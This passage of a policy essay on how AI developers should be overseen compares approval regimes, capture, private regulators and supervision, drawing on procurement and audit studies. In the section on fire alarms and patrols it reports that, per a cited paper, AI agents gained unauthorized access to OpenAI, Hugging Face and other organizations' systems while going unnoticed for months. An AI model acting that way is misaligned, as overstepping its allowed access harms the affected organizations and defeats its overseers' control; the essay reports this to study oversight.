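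Critics of AI oversight argue that delay loses money, helps China and reduces learning. Ball writes that developers earn back a large part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that America is only six to nine months ahead and said, "So really, every month counts." If he is right about the lead, delaying every American release by a month would use up 11 to 17 percent of it, assuming that Chinese companies kept up their pace.

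Ball's argument bears most directly on the quality of decisions. He thinks developers can discover what good safeguards look like only by watching large numbers of people use their models. A regulator who delays a release until the model is safe may therefore keep the developer from learning how to make it safer. This is convincing for safeguards that are too strict or that clever users can get around, since a developer can fix those within days, but much less convincing for a danger that could do $2 billion of damage before anyone noticed. Releasing the model to a few trusted customers would provide some of the experience at less risk, though not on the scale Ball has in mind.

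In the one early test of how officials behave, they said yes much sooner than Ball expected. He predicted in June that the government would answer "no" to every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. In July, Axios reported that the government had given the nod to the latest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before their wide release, even though the voluntary framework was still unfinished. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process "very productive", but he had good reason to be polite, and the government's earlier order restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 had shown how far officials would go.

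One reason may be that delay is much more visible in AI than in medicine. Patients who would benefit from an unapproved drug often don't know it exists. A company with a finished model knows what it is losing each week, and its chief executive can complain to the president. This would make an AI regulator less likely to wrongly block a model than the drug comparison suggests, and more likely to wrongly clear one.

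Legislators can also counter excessive caution by setting a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analyzed a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let it block them. Developers could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time, so officials couldn't delay a release indefinitely. The institute objects that the requirement would then matter only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

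### Whose interests the overseer serves

Regulators can also come to serve interests other than the public's. When they serve the industry they regulate, economists call it regulatory capture. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that capture needn't involve corruption. Officials who deal with the same companies every week, and who know less than those companies about a difficult technology, find it hard not to defer to them.

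Large incumbents may then get rules that they can afford to follow but their challengers can't. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has said that state laws could hurt smaller developers, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Critics have accused OpenAI of seeking this kind of protection from competition. Ball worries less about this because technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competition in recent decades.

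Ball is more worried about the other groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A single powerful regulator would give all of them one place to apply pressure. A profession might ask for a rule requiring one of its licensed members to review any AI output that competes with its work. Ball accepts that these groups have a right to lobby, but he thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, and that a supposedly technical agency would let politicians avoid them.

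The harm depends on which of these groups captures the agency. An agency entirely under the large developers' influence would approve whatever they wanted to release, so their decisions would be much the same as without it. But the public would pay for a useless agency and might trust its approvals too much, and small rivals would suffer. An agency under the influence of threatened professions could do more direct damage by blocking useful products for reasons unrelated to safety. Politicians can also influence an agency, which is Londoño's main fear.

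Ball's remedy is to let several licensed private bodies compete to oversee developers, so that no single office is worth capturing. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations follow a similar idea. A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends them by comparing them to financial auditors, since public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean report. But a developer that can choose its overseer may choose a lenient one. Ball acknowledges this danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it.

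Companies can still lobby when there is no regulator, and lobbying is easier in private talks than in a proceeding with published reasons. Londoño describes how Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House over its model after another company raised the alarm, and how the public learned of the claims only through the press.

### Rules that go out of date

Ball wrote in June that if the administration produced a safety standard the next day, it might be irrelevant by September. A statute takes far longer to change than an agency standard.

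Rules that depend on how much computing is used to train a model are especially likely to become outdated. Around the end of 2024, developers began to get much better results by training language models further, rewarding them for solving problems. Ball notes that many thresholds written before then would have missed these "reasoning" models, even though they were clearly at the frontier.

A fixed threshold for training compute can become too high or too low as methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls by three quarters each year, roughly the rate Ball cites. If a model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one will take 5 × 10^25 next year, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. But if companies keep spending more on training, models that are no longer remarkable will cross the threshold, and small firms will face duties that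 legislators meant for the largest companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws should cover large developers as organizations, regardless of which models they build. Such a law would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and it would still work if models changed every day. The details can then go in documents that are easier to revise than a statute. State laws already require developers to update their published safety frameworks periodically, as Ball points out, so a company that learns of a new danger can revise its framework without waiting for a legislature. Voluntary promises also go out of date, and no law requires companies to revise them.

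Ball's deeper concern, he told 80,000 Hours, is that by making rules early we will "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". He also said in the interview that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". Waiting lets legislators learn from real incidents, and it does little harm as long as the early incidents are small. A law with an expiry date would reduce the danger of lock-in without requiring legislators to wait for a large incident.

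Regulating companies instead of models also leaves a gap. At the pace of progress Ball describes, a reduction of three quarters a year, a capability that only the largest companies can afford today will cost a sixteenth as much in two years. A small firm could then build it without being covered by a law written for large developers.

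## The case that the form of oversight decides

The debate over whether experts should answer to anyone is much older than AI. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps among people who study legislatures. One assumes that officials will use their expertise to mislead politicians, so delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. The other points to how much oversight legislatures do and assumes it is enough.

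Supporters of the third position think oversight can improve or degrade AI developers' decisions, depending on who reviews a decision, when, with what information and with what power to change it. They could support one bill and oppose another with the same stated purpose.

*Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) supports this view with a mathematical model in which an agency writes a regulation and an overseer, such as a court, can only accept or reject it. The agency can improve the regulation by working harder, but the overseer, like Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner, sees only part of that work. A judge can tell whether the agency kept a thorough record and answered objections, but may not be able to tell whether its science is sound.

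Some invented numbers apply the same logic to a developer that needs a regulator's approval. The developer spends *v* weeks on work that she can see, such as documented tests, and *h* weeks on work that she can't, such as thinking up new attacks. The quality of the release is

20√*v* + 20√*h*.

Each point of quality is worth $1 million to the developer, and each week of work costs it $10 million. Left alone, it spends one week on each kind of work and reaches a quality of 40. If the regulator insists on 60, the developer increases the visible work to four weeks. It still does only one week of hidden work, because more wouldn't help persuade her and would cost more than it was worth.

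Quality has risen by half, but the developer has used five weeks when 2.25 weeks on each kind of work, or 4.5 in all, would have had the same result. Its profit is $10 million instead of $15 million. If it could earn $12 million by cancelling the release and reassigning its engineers, it would cancel, even though a release that satisfied both sides was possible.

Whether the veto helps overall depends on the original problem. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson separate slack, where an agency doesn't work hard enough, from drift, where it pursues goals that society doesn't share. If the main problem is slack, an overseer who is harder to satisfy than the public helps, provided she doesn't make the agency give up. If it is drift, her veto helps only when it deters the agency from acting at all, and either abolishing the oversight or banning the activity would work at least as well. So a demanding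 reviewer could help with a developer that tests too little, but extra testing won't fix a product that society doesn't want. The model also assumes that both sides share basic values and disagree only about trade-offs, which is more plausible for an agency than for a company competing with rivals.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for Congress to monitor agencies. In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). With a fire alarm, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch an agency and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that rarely patrols hasn't necessarily abandoned oversight, because fire alarms can do the same job with less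 effort from Congress. Among the state AI laws, California's whistleblower protection works like a fire alarm and Illinois's annual audit works like a patrol.

Fire-alarm oversight works only if someone notices a problem and reports it. A farmer whose subsidy doesn't arrive notices and can write to his representative, but a dangerous AI model that is still inside a company has no victims yet. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* lists whistleblowers, interest groups and constituents as the people who raise alarms. Of these, only the whistleblower is likely to know what happens in a developer's test environment.

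Even insiders may not recognize what they see. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized network traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In the meantime, the company's AI agents compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company.

Patrols have trouble detecting rare events. OpenAI's disclosure of what had happened prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. If each incident was in a single transcript, an inspector who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had less than a 3 percent chance of seeing one. To be useful, a patrol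 would need all the records and software that could search them. It would also help inspectors to know what to look for, which they could learn from disclosures like OpenAI's.

Who does the monitoring also matters. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles Police Department as its example, warns that officials under external monitoring can worry too much about being investigated. Internal monitoring avoids this, but relies on overseers who are biased against the public the agency serves.

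### Officials with wide powers

Bank supervisors can read a bank's internal documents, interview its staff at any level and examine a new product before it goes on sale. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay by Wills for the research organization GovAI, proposes giving officials similar powers over AI companies. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the company submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, request more information when something worried them and observe internal meetings. They would also learn about models that a company used only internally, where there are no customers to complain about problems.

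Supervisors would have discretion to start with informal advice and move on to requiring changes, delaying a launch or, in extreme cases, revoking a license. Wills expects companies to cooperate because those that are open with supervisors could receive lighter treatment. This partly answers Aghion and Tirole's worry that a developer will do less research if an overseer is likely to overrule it, since a supervisor who mostly advises won't overrule it often.

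Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson are more doubtful about the value of compulsory disclosure. In their model, an agency has no reason to hide its work, because visible work helps it win approval. They would rather improve the overseer's expertise or make disclosure easier. But the agency in the model has only its own effort to reveal. A developer might gladly show officials 200 careful tests and still want to hide one that went badly, and the power to demand documents would help officials find that one.

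The government would employ the supervisors, but Wills's essay doesn't settle whether taxpayers or developers would fund them, or who could dismiss a bad one. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, acknowledges that supervisors have real power with "(at times) limited accountability or oversight", but adds that they often use that power effectively.

Wills also expects problems with capture, because developers can offer supervisors much higher salaries than the government can. Supervisors might act arbitrarily or gradually widen their remit, and hackers might target the secrets in their files. In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Bennett wants officials to monitor individual companies continuously and build expertise in each, but singles out capture as a problem.

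### Private regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that companies have no democratic authority to decide which risks are acceptable. Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They first proposed a solution in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them, and every developer would have to hire one of these regulators.

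They use biological weapons as an example. The government would set a date by which each frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts would license only companies whose methods justified high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists produce certain toxins.

Each private regulator would decide what information it needed. A regulator of self-driving cars, for instance, might require access to the data the cars produce. Developers would pay the regulators' fees and could switch to one that was cheaper or more efficient. The government could suspend or revoke the license of any regulator that failed to achieve the required outcomes, which in principle would keep regulators from competing on leniency.

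Hadfield and Clark admit that a market of private regulators could fail if there were too few clients. If each regulator needed three clients to survive, the six companies that signed the White House accord could support only two regulators. Those two might collude, or regulate developers leniently to keep their business. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market formally, also raises the possibility that AI companies would buy the start-ups meant to regulate them.

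The government would still have to watch the private regulators closely. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which faced no liability for mistaken ratings and no formal government oversight. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, before which the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to properly oversee Boeing's certification of its own aircraft. Their scheme would need fewer government experts than direct regulation, but they concede that those experts would still be hard to recruit.

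Rare disasters are a harder problem for a system that judges regulators by outcomes. Suppose two regulators have five clients each, and the annual chance of a serious incident is 1 percent for each client of the good regulator and 2 percent for each client of the bad one. If the risks are independent, the good regulator has about a 61 percent chance of a clean record after ten years and the bad one has about a 36 percent chance. The government would learn little from a clean decade about which regulator it was dealing with. The expert panel in the weapons example avoids this problem by judging a regulator's methods, but that requires the technical skill that government was short of in the first place.

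### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball took much of his 2025 proposal from Hadfield and Clark but made participation voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer that joined one would face an audit every year. In return, victims couldn't sue it for harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would remain liable if a model escaped from its test environment and harmed someone.

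Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a fraudster over the phone can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will have at least as many uses and misuses. He also objects that lawsuits would have judges and juries who lack AI expertise write the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time.

The protection reduces a developer's own reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a developer that bore 30 percent of expected losses saved $1.8 million by taking a precaution that cut those losses by $6 million. If certification removed two thirds of that burden, the developer would save only $600,000. The private body would then have to require the precautions that the threat of lawsuits had encouraged.

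To discourage developers from choosing a lenient body, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a body's license for negligence, all of that body's clients lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient body saves a client $5 million a year and losing protection would cost the client $100 million. Choosing the lenient body then pays only if the chance of revocation is below 5 percent a year. But if one body certified every leading developer, revoking its license would expose them all to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate.

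The audits would give the private bodies inside information, but Ball leaves the bodies' methods open because he wants them to experiment, for example with AI agents that monitor compliance automatically. He doesn't say who should pay them, though he expects philanthropists to be interested and private money to be ample. To keep them independent, he suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion who come from the industry. A developer that dislikes the terms can stay out and remain exposed to lawsuits. Ball regards this choice as a test of whether his system works better than ordinary liability, but it also means the public can't count on every dangerous developer joining.

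### Where the positions disagree on the facts

These designs give different people the power to act on what they learn. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators today can warn a developer but can't stop it. They consider the power to stop a system "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested that power. They also suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, which measures oversight better than counting reports or inspections.

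People who hold the three positions expect the evidence to show different things. The table simplifies the positions, and someone could agree with one on inspections and another on disclosure.

| Question | Oversight improves decisions | Oversight makes decisions worse | The form decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts work less well when someone can overrule them? | Not enough to outweigh the benefits | Yes | Mainly when the overseer knows little or interferes often |
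| Does having to justify a decision improve it? | Yes | No, it mostly adds paperwork | It depends on what the reviewer asks, and when |
| Can politicians steer expert bodies well? | Well enough | No, they know too little and have other interests | They are better at setting goals than at deciding cases |
| Do inspections prevent rare disasters? | Yes | No, they draw effort toward whatever inspectors can measure | It depends on the inspectors' access, skill and independence |
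| Do developers decide well without binding rules? | Not when others bear the harm or a rival is close | Better than they would under officials | Only where customers, courts or insurers can make carelessness expensive |
| Does compulsory disclosure change what developers do? | Yes | It changes their documents more than their conduct | Only if someone can understand the disclosures and act on them |
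| Do officials use the power to stop a release well? | Often enough to justify it | No, they block too much or yield to political pressure | Only with clear standards, enough expertise and limits on delay |

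## Do closely controlled officials perform worse?

Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that people put less effort into a decision when someone else is likely to overrule them. Economists have tested versions of this idea on officials who buy office supplies and build village roads. Those jobs have little in common with training AI, but researchers can measure how well officials do them, which nobody can yet do for frontier AI releases.

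### An experiment with procurement officers in Punjab

Each government office in the Pakistani province of Punjab has a procurement officer who buys its supplies. If a teacher needs pens, the officer collects quotes, chooses a vendor, takes delivery and sends the paperwork to the Accountant General, a federal agency with a branch in each district. The vendor is paid only after that branch approves the purchase, and the branch can delay approval by asking for more documents. VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary of the research, reports that officers under this system paid between 3.5 and 115 rupees for pens worth 25.

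In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues randomly divided about 600 officers in 26 districts into four groups. One group got more autonomy, another got performance pay, a third group got both, and the fourth continued as before. Officers with more autonomy received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash that they could spend without approval. For their other purchases, the finance department sent out a list limiting the documents that the Accountant General could demand. Officers with performance pay competed for bonuses that a committee awarded for value for money. The top 7.5% earned an extra two months' salary, and the bottom quarter got no bonus.

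The researchers compared more than 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products, and recorded each item's features to account for differences between items. Autonomy alone cut prices by about 9% with no loss of quality. Performance pay alone cut them by about 3%, which could easily have been due to chance.

Officers with more autonomy also spent 16% more time on procurement, as we would expect if the risk of being overruled discourages effort. Vendors charge more when they expect to wait for payment, but that explains only part of the saving. Even if the cash spared vendors a six-month wait, they would have to charge 242% annual interest for the delay to explain the whole saving.

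Punjab's procurement rules name value for money as a goal, but under the old system the Accountant General checked documents, which also led officers to worry more about paperwork than about price. Many more of them said that incomplete paperwork would seriously damage their careers than said overpaying would. This is much what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts, since people who are judged on only part of their work tend to neglect the rest.

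### Monitors have their own failings

In Aghion and Tirole's model the overseer is the principal, but in Punjab the overseer was another civil servant, an agent who might want a bribe or simply be slow. Bandiera and colleagues therefore built a model in which both the officer and the monitor can be good or bad, where "bad" can mean lazy or corrupt. The table shows the price of an item whose lowest possible price is 100, using numbers they chose for illustration.

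| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good monitor disciplines a bad officer, which lowers the price from 123 to 113. A bad monitor raises a bad officer's price from 123 to 138, because two people now want bribes or cause delays. Bad monitors raise prices most when the officer is good, from 100 to 135.

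If half the officers are bad, the average price is 111.5 without monitors, 106.5 with good monitors and 136.5 with bad ones. Giving monitors a veto therefore lowers the average only if fewer than one monitor in six is bad. Even if every officer were bad, a veto would raise prices if more than 40% of monitors were bad. Monitors have to be clearly better than the officers they monitor, but Bandiera and colleagues point out that both usually come from the same culture and face the same temptations.

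The model also explains why bonuses did so little. If a bonus made every bad officer act like a good one, the price would fall from 113 to 100 under a good monitor, but only from 138 to 135 under a bad monitor, who would take most of the benefit, for instance by demanding a larger bribe.

To test this, the researchers identified bad monitors by the share of their approvals that came in June. Offices in Punjab lose any money they haven't spent by the end of that month, so a monitor who sits on paperwork all year approves a large share of it then. Autonomy made no difference to prices where June's share was below 22%, but it cut prices by up to 15% under slower monitors. Performance pay, by contrast, cut prices by about 6% under the quicker monitors and had no effect once June's share reached 48%.

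This comparison fits the model well, but the researchers hadn't planned it before the experiment began, so it deserves less confidence than the overall 9%. We also can't tell from June's share whether a monitor is corrupt or overworked.

Officers in the experiment could spend the cash without prior approval, but auditors could still examine all of the spending after the financial year ended. The 9% saving is therefore evidence against giving slow monitors a veto, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody checked. The experiment was also too short to show whether jobs with more autonomy would attract more dishonest applicants.

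### Management in Nigeria and Ghana

*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2016) covers a much wider range of government work. It compares a survey of management in Nigerian public organizations with engineers' independent assessments of 4,700 projects. Organizations that gave staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer.

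In the 2014 working paper of the same title, an organization one standard deviation above average in autonomy (higher than about 84% of organizations on a bell curve) had an 18% higher completion rate. An organization one standard deviation above average in incentives and monitoring had a 14% lower completion rate. Completion rates had plenty of room to improve, since 38% of the projects never started.

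In Ghana, Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2018), in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, found the same pattern across 3,600 projects.

These are correlations, because nobody assigned autonomy at random. A minister might send inspectors to a department because its projects are unfinished, and leave a successful department alone. Closely monitored departments would then have worse records even if monitoring helped them. The 4,700 Nigerian projects also belonged to only 63 organizations, so the comparison of management styles is based on 63 cases.

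Both studies combine monitoring with incentives in a single measure, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from monitoring. Rasul and his co-authors suggest that officials with several duties neglect some of them when managers reward others. For Ghana, they also point to officials trying to influence decisions in their own favor. These explanations are plausible, but they concern managers inside an organization. An outside auditor with a legal duty to check one thing might do less harm, or more because she knows less about the work.

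Completion is also a crude measure of a good decision, because it gives officials credit for finishing a road that nobody needs and penalizes them for wisely abandoning a project. The equivalent for AI would be judging developers by how many models they release.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied officials whose main failing was theft. The 608 villages in the study, all on Java, were each about to build a road as part of a government project worth about $8,900 on average. Normally a village had a 4% chance of an audit. Before construction began, Olken arranged for some villages, chosen at random, to be told that government auditors would definitely come. The auditors could not veto the road, but they would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

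To find out how much money went missing, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. They combined these measurements with surveys of local prices and wages to estimate what the road had actually cost. They also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears during construction when nobody steals any.

About 28% of reported spending on the road's main items was missing in villages without the promised audit, compared with about 19% in villages with it. Olken estimates the effect at eight or nine percentage points in most of his calculations, but at less than five in one, where the difference could be due to chance. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that had already received an early visit did no better than those still waiting for one. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have been enough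 to change officials' behavior.

A lot of money still disappeared when an audit was certain, because the findings seldom led to punishment. The auditors found at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as a missing receipt or a badly kept ledger. These could embarrass an official but rarely proved that he had stolen anything, and prosecutions were rare. Audits are more useful when someone will punish what they find. They worked best where the village head faced reelection within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending went missing there.

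Officials may also have switched to a kind of favoritism that the auditors didn't look for. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Only 30% of households had any such work. Olken leans toward seeing the hiring of relatives as a substitute for theft, but acknowledges that an official worried about an audit might have hired them because he trusted them to work hard.

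In another part of the experiment, Olken tried something closer to McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarm. He had hundreds of invitations distributed for the meetings where officials account for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing barely changed, because missing wages fell while missing gravel and rock did not. Olken suspects that workers came to claim their own pay and that nobody had much personal reason to argue about gravel. If he is right, an AI company's customers might complain about faults that cost them money but not report dangers to other people.

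### How audits changed buying in Chile

Chile's audits also came after the fact, but they led officials to buy through direct contracts, which the government was trying to discourage. Officials could award these contracts to a supplier they chose if they gave an accepted reason. The government wanted public bodies to use open auctions instead, in which any qualified firm can bid.

Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, used a secret score that helped Chile's comptroller decide whom to audit. Public bodies just above certain cutoffs were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than similar bodies just below. Those above the cutoffs then put about 7 to 9 percentage points less of their spending through auctions and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts. They justified over half of the increase in direct contracts by claiming an emergency, which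 is hard for an auditor to disprove.

The comptroller later carried out extra audits of 105 contracts and recorded every check. Auditors made about 51 checks and found about 4.5 faults on the average auction, compared with 19 checks and 1.8 faults on the average direct contract. That is roughly one fault for every 11 checks in either case, so auctions had more faults because there was more to check, not because officials were noticeably more careless with them.

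Formal punishment was uncommon, but when the researchers surveyed 213 procurement officers, 73% rated the consequences of such faults as at least as bad as a 5% pay cut. Many expected reprimands or damage to their careers.

Fewer firms competed for contracts after the audits, and suppliers new to a public body were less likely to win. Prices rose by roughly 10 to 15% in a group of products the researchers could compare. That estimate covers a small part of total spending, and they deliberately chose products for which officials had moved away from auctions, so it doesn't represent Chilean purchasing as a whole. The cutoffs also changed the chance of an audit too little to reliably estimate what a single audit did. By the second year the effect had shrunk by about half.

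Chile had low corruption and a capable comptroller, so the problem was mainly the checklist. Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors could check only a sample of the steps in an auction and look more closely at officials' reasons for avoiding an auction.

### Distrust in the laboratory

Officials in Chile were protecting themselves, but control can also reduce some of the goodwill toward an overseer. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this with a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). The agent starts with 120 points and decides how many to give up, and the principal receives two points for each one. Before the agent chooses, the principal can require a small minimum or let the agent give any amount.

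Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and many of them saw it as a sign of distrust. Purely selfish agents would give nothing unless forced, so with them a minimum should only help the principal. Principals who set a low minimum earned less on average than those who set none. At the highest minimum, the forced contribution made up for the drop in voluntary giving.

Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times in a 2012 paper. They again found that control reduced agents' goodwill, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefits of control. The game also leaves out anything an agent might hide and any harm to third parties. At an AI developer, lost goodwill would matter most among engineers who look for new dangers on their own initiative, because regulation can't require good ideas. Filing an incident report depends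 much less on enthusiasm.

### Which conditions hold for an AI developer

The results from Punjab and Indonesia are consistent, because both favor after-the-fact audit. In Punjab, a slow monitor could no longer veto officers' purchases, but the officers still faced a later audit. In Indonesia, a later audit became certain. One reason to expect after-the-fact audit to do well, according to Bandiera and colleagues, is that an official has less to gain from bribing a monitor who can't block the purchase.

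The effect of close control also depends on officials' own motives, and it does more harm when they would have behaved well anyway. Where village officials were stealing a quarter of a road's budget, auditors had a lot of theft to prevent. Bandiera and colleagues also cite cross-country research by Bosio and others, which found that laws restricting procurement work in most poor countries but do harm in richer ones.

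Like the village officials, a developer's managers can gain from skimping while other people bear the loss, even if the managers aren't dishonest. Officers in Punjab who had more freedom put more time into finding cheaper pens, as the government wanted, but a developer with more freedom might put its extra effort into launching sooner. The 9% saving is therefore weak evidence for leaving developers alone, although it is a good reason to be wary of giving a slow agency a veto over them.

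Auditing after the fact works best when mistakes are small or reversible. Overpaying for pens wastes a few rupees at a time, and a village official can be made to return stolen money in public. A developer can't recall a model that others have already copied, and may be unable to pay for the damage. Bandiera and colleagues found no sign that autonomy made extremely high prices more common, but even an extremely high price for printing paper causes only a small loss.

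If the possible loss is large enough, prior approval can be worth the delay even when most reviews achieve nothing. But the reviewer has to recognize the dangerous releases, and if the reviewer catches only half of them, they would have to be twice as common to justify the same delay.

The quality of the monitor would be harder to judge for AI than it was in Punjab. An agency's delays are easy to count, and Congress could publish the share of reviews that finish on time. But an official who approves every model within a week may be efficient or may not be examining the models. Olken could dig up a road to check his auditors' findings. Villages with better paperwork scores had less money missing, but no one has shown that AI developers with better paperwork release safer models.

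Chile's experience bears most directly on audits of safety frameworks. Suppose one developer promises 50 tests in its framework and another promises five. If auditors check only whether developers kept their promises, they have ten times as many chances to find a lapse at the first. That developer may then be tempted to promise fewer tests the next year. Auditors could reduce that temptation by asking the second developer why it left out the other 45 tests.

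## Does having to justify a decision improve it?

Chilean officials who expected an audit chose contracts that gave auditors less to question. Psychologists have studied whether people also think more carefully about a decision when they expect to explain it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when accountability reduces errors of judgment and when it makes them worse.

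They found that accountability makes people more self-critical only when they know before deciding that someone will ask for their reasons, don't know that person's views, and respect that person. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Julie Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

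### When people criticize their own reasoning

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised some people anonymity and told the others to expect to justify their views to another participant, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone of undisclosed views. Half the people wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards.

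Two coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric got a 1. Someone who expressed both disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person got a 3, and someone who also tried to weigh the two sides got a 5.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
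|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

The most complex thoughts came from people who hadn't yet taken a position and didn't know whom they would have to justify themselves to. They couldn't prepare for one set of objections, so they had to imagine several.

People who knew the audience's politics had the easier option of agreeing with it. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, people who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position averaged 4.8 with no audience, 5.5 for a liberal and 4.4 for a conservative. The shift disappeared among people who had to state a position before writing anything, which suggests it wasn't simple flattery. Tetlock and colleagues think that people imagined the other person's point of view and partly adopted it. A developer that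 knows officials want a quick release could likewise convince itself that a quick release is right.

Participants who had already taken a position thought about it in simpler terms when they had to justify it than when they didn't. They spent their effort on reasons why they were right. All the accountable participants had known from the start that they would have to explain themselves, so a warning alone wasn't enough, and they also had to think before committing themselves. A duty to justify the invented company's release would do little good if the chief executive had announced a launch date before the testers began.

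Fear of losing their jobs can make people more defensive in this way. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which managers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board.

The 1989 experiment didn't test whether people respected their audience. Lerner and Tetlock, quoted by Beck, warn that people may assert their own views more strongly or stop trying if they think an illegitimate audience wants to influence them. People have little reason to anticipate someone's objections if they expect that person to be ignorant or dishonest. Engineers might react this way to an official who can't understand their tests.

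The largest gain in the table is about half a point on a seven-point scale, and complex thinking can still be wrong. Other experiments have measured accuracy and bias more directly, with mixed results. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites studies in which accountable people estimated probabilities better and paid more attention to evidence against their views, and others in which they were more easily distracted by weak evidence and more reluctant to take risks or accept ambiguity. An accountable executive who sees 6 break-ins in 200 attempts, and hears a tester doubt that figure, might therefore delay the model's release mainly because a delay is easier to defend. Whether that is a mistake depends on how dangerous the model is.

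### Students and professional regulators

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. It found that accountability has many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, but warned that the findings don't always carry over to public administration. The most frequent effect was that accountable people took longer to decide, which helps only if they use the time to think.

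Aleksovska's team (2019) started with 7,022 database records and looked mainly at published work. Journals tend to prefer experiments that find an effect, so this literature may make accountability look more powerful than it is. About 83% of the studies took place in laboratories and 73% used students. Effects were consistently smaller among professionals.

Thomas Schillemans, one of the reviewers, then used a more realistic task in the experiments he describes in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022). Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about the head of a bankrupt semipublic organization, half suggesting mismanagement and half innocence. They couldn't take notes or look back. They rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified their rating from memory.

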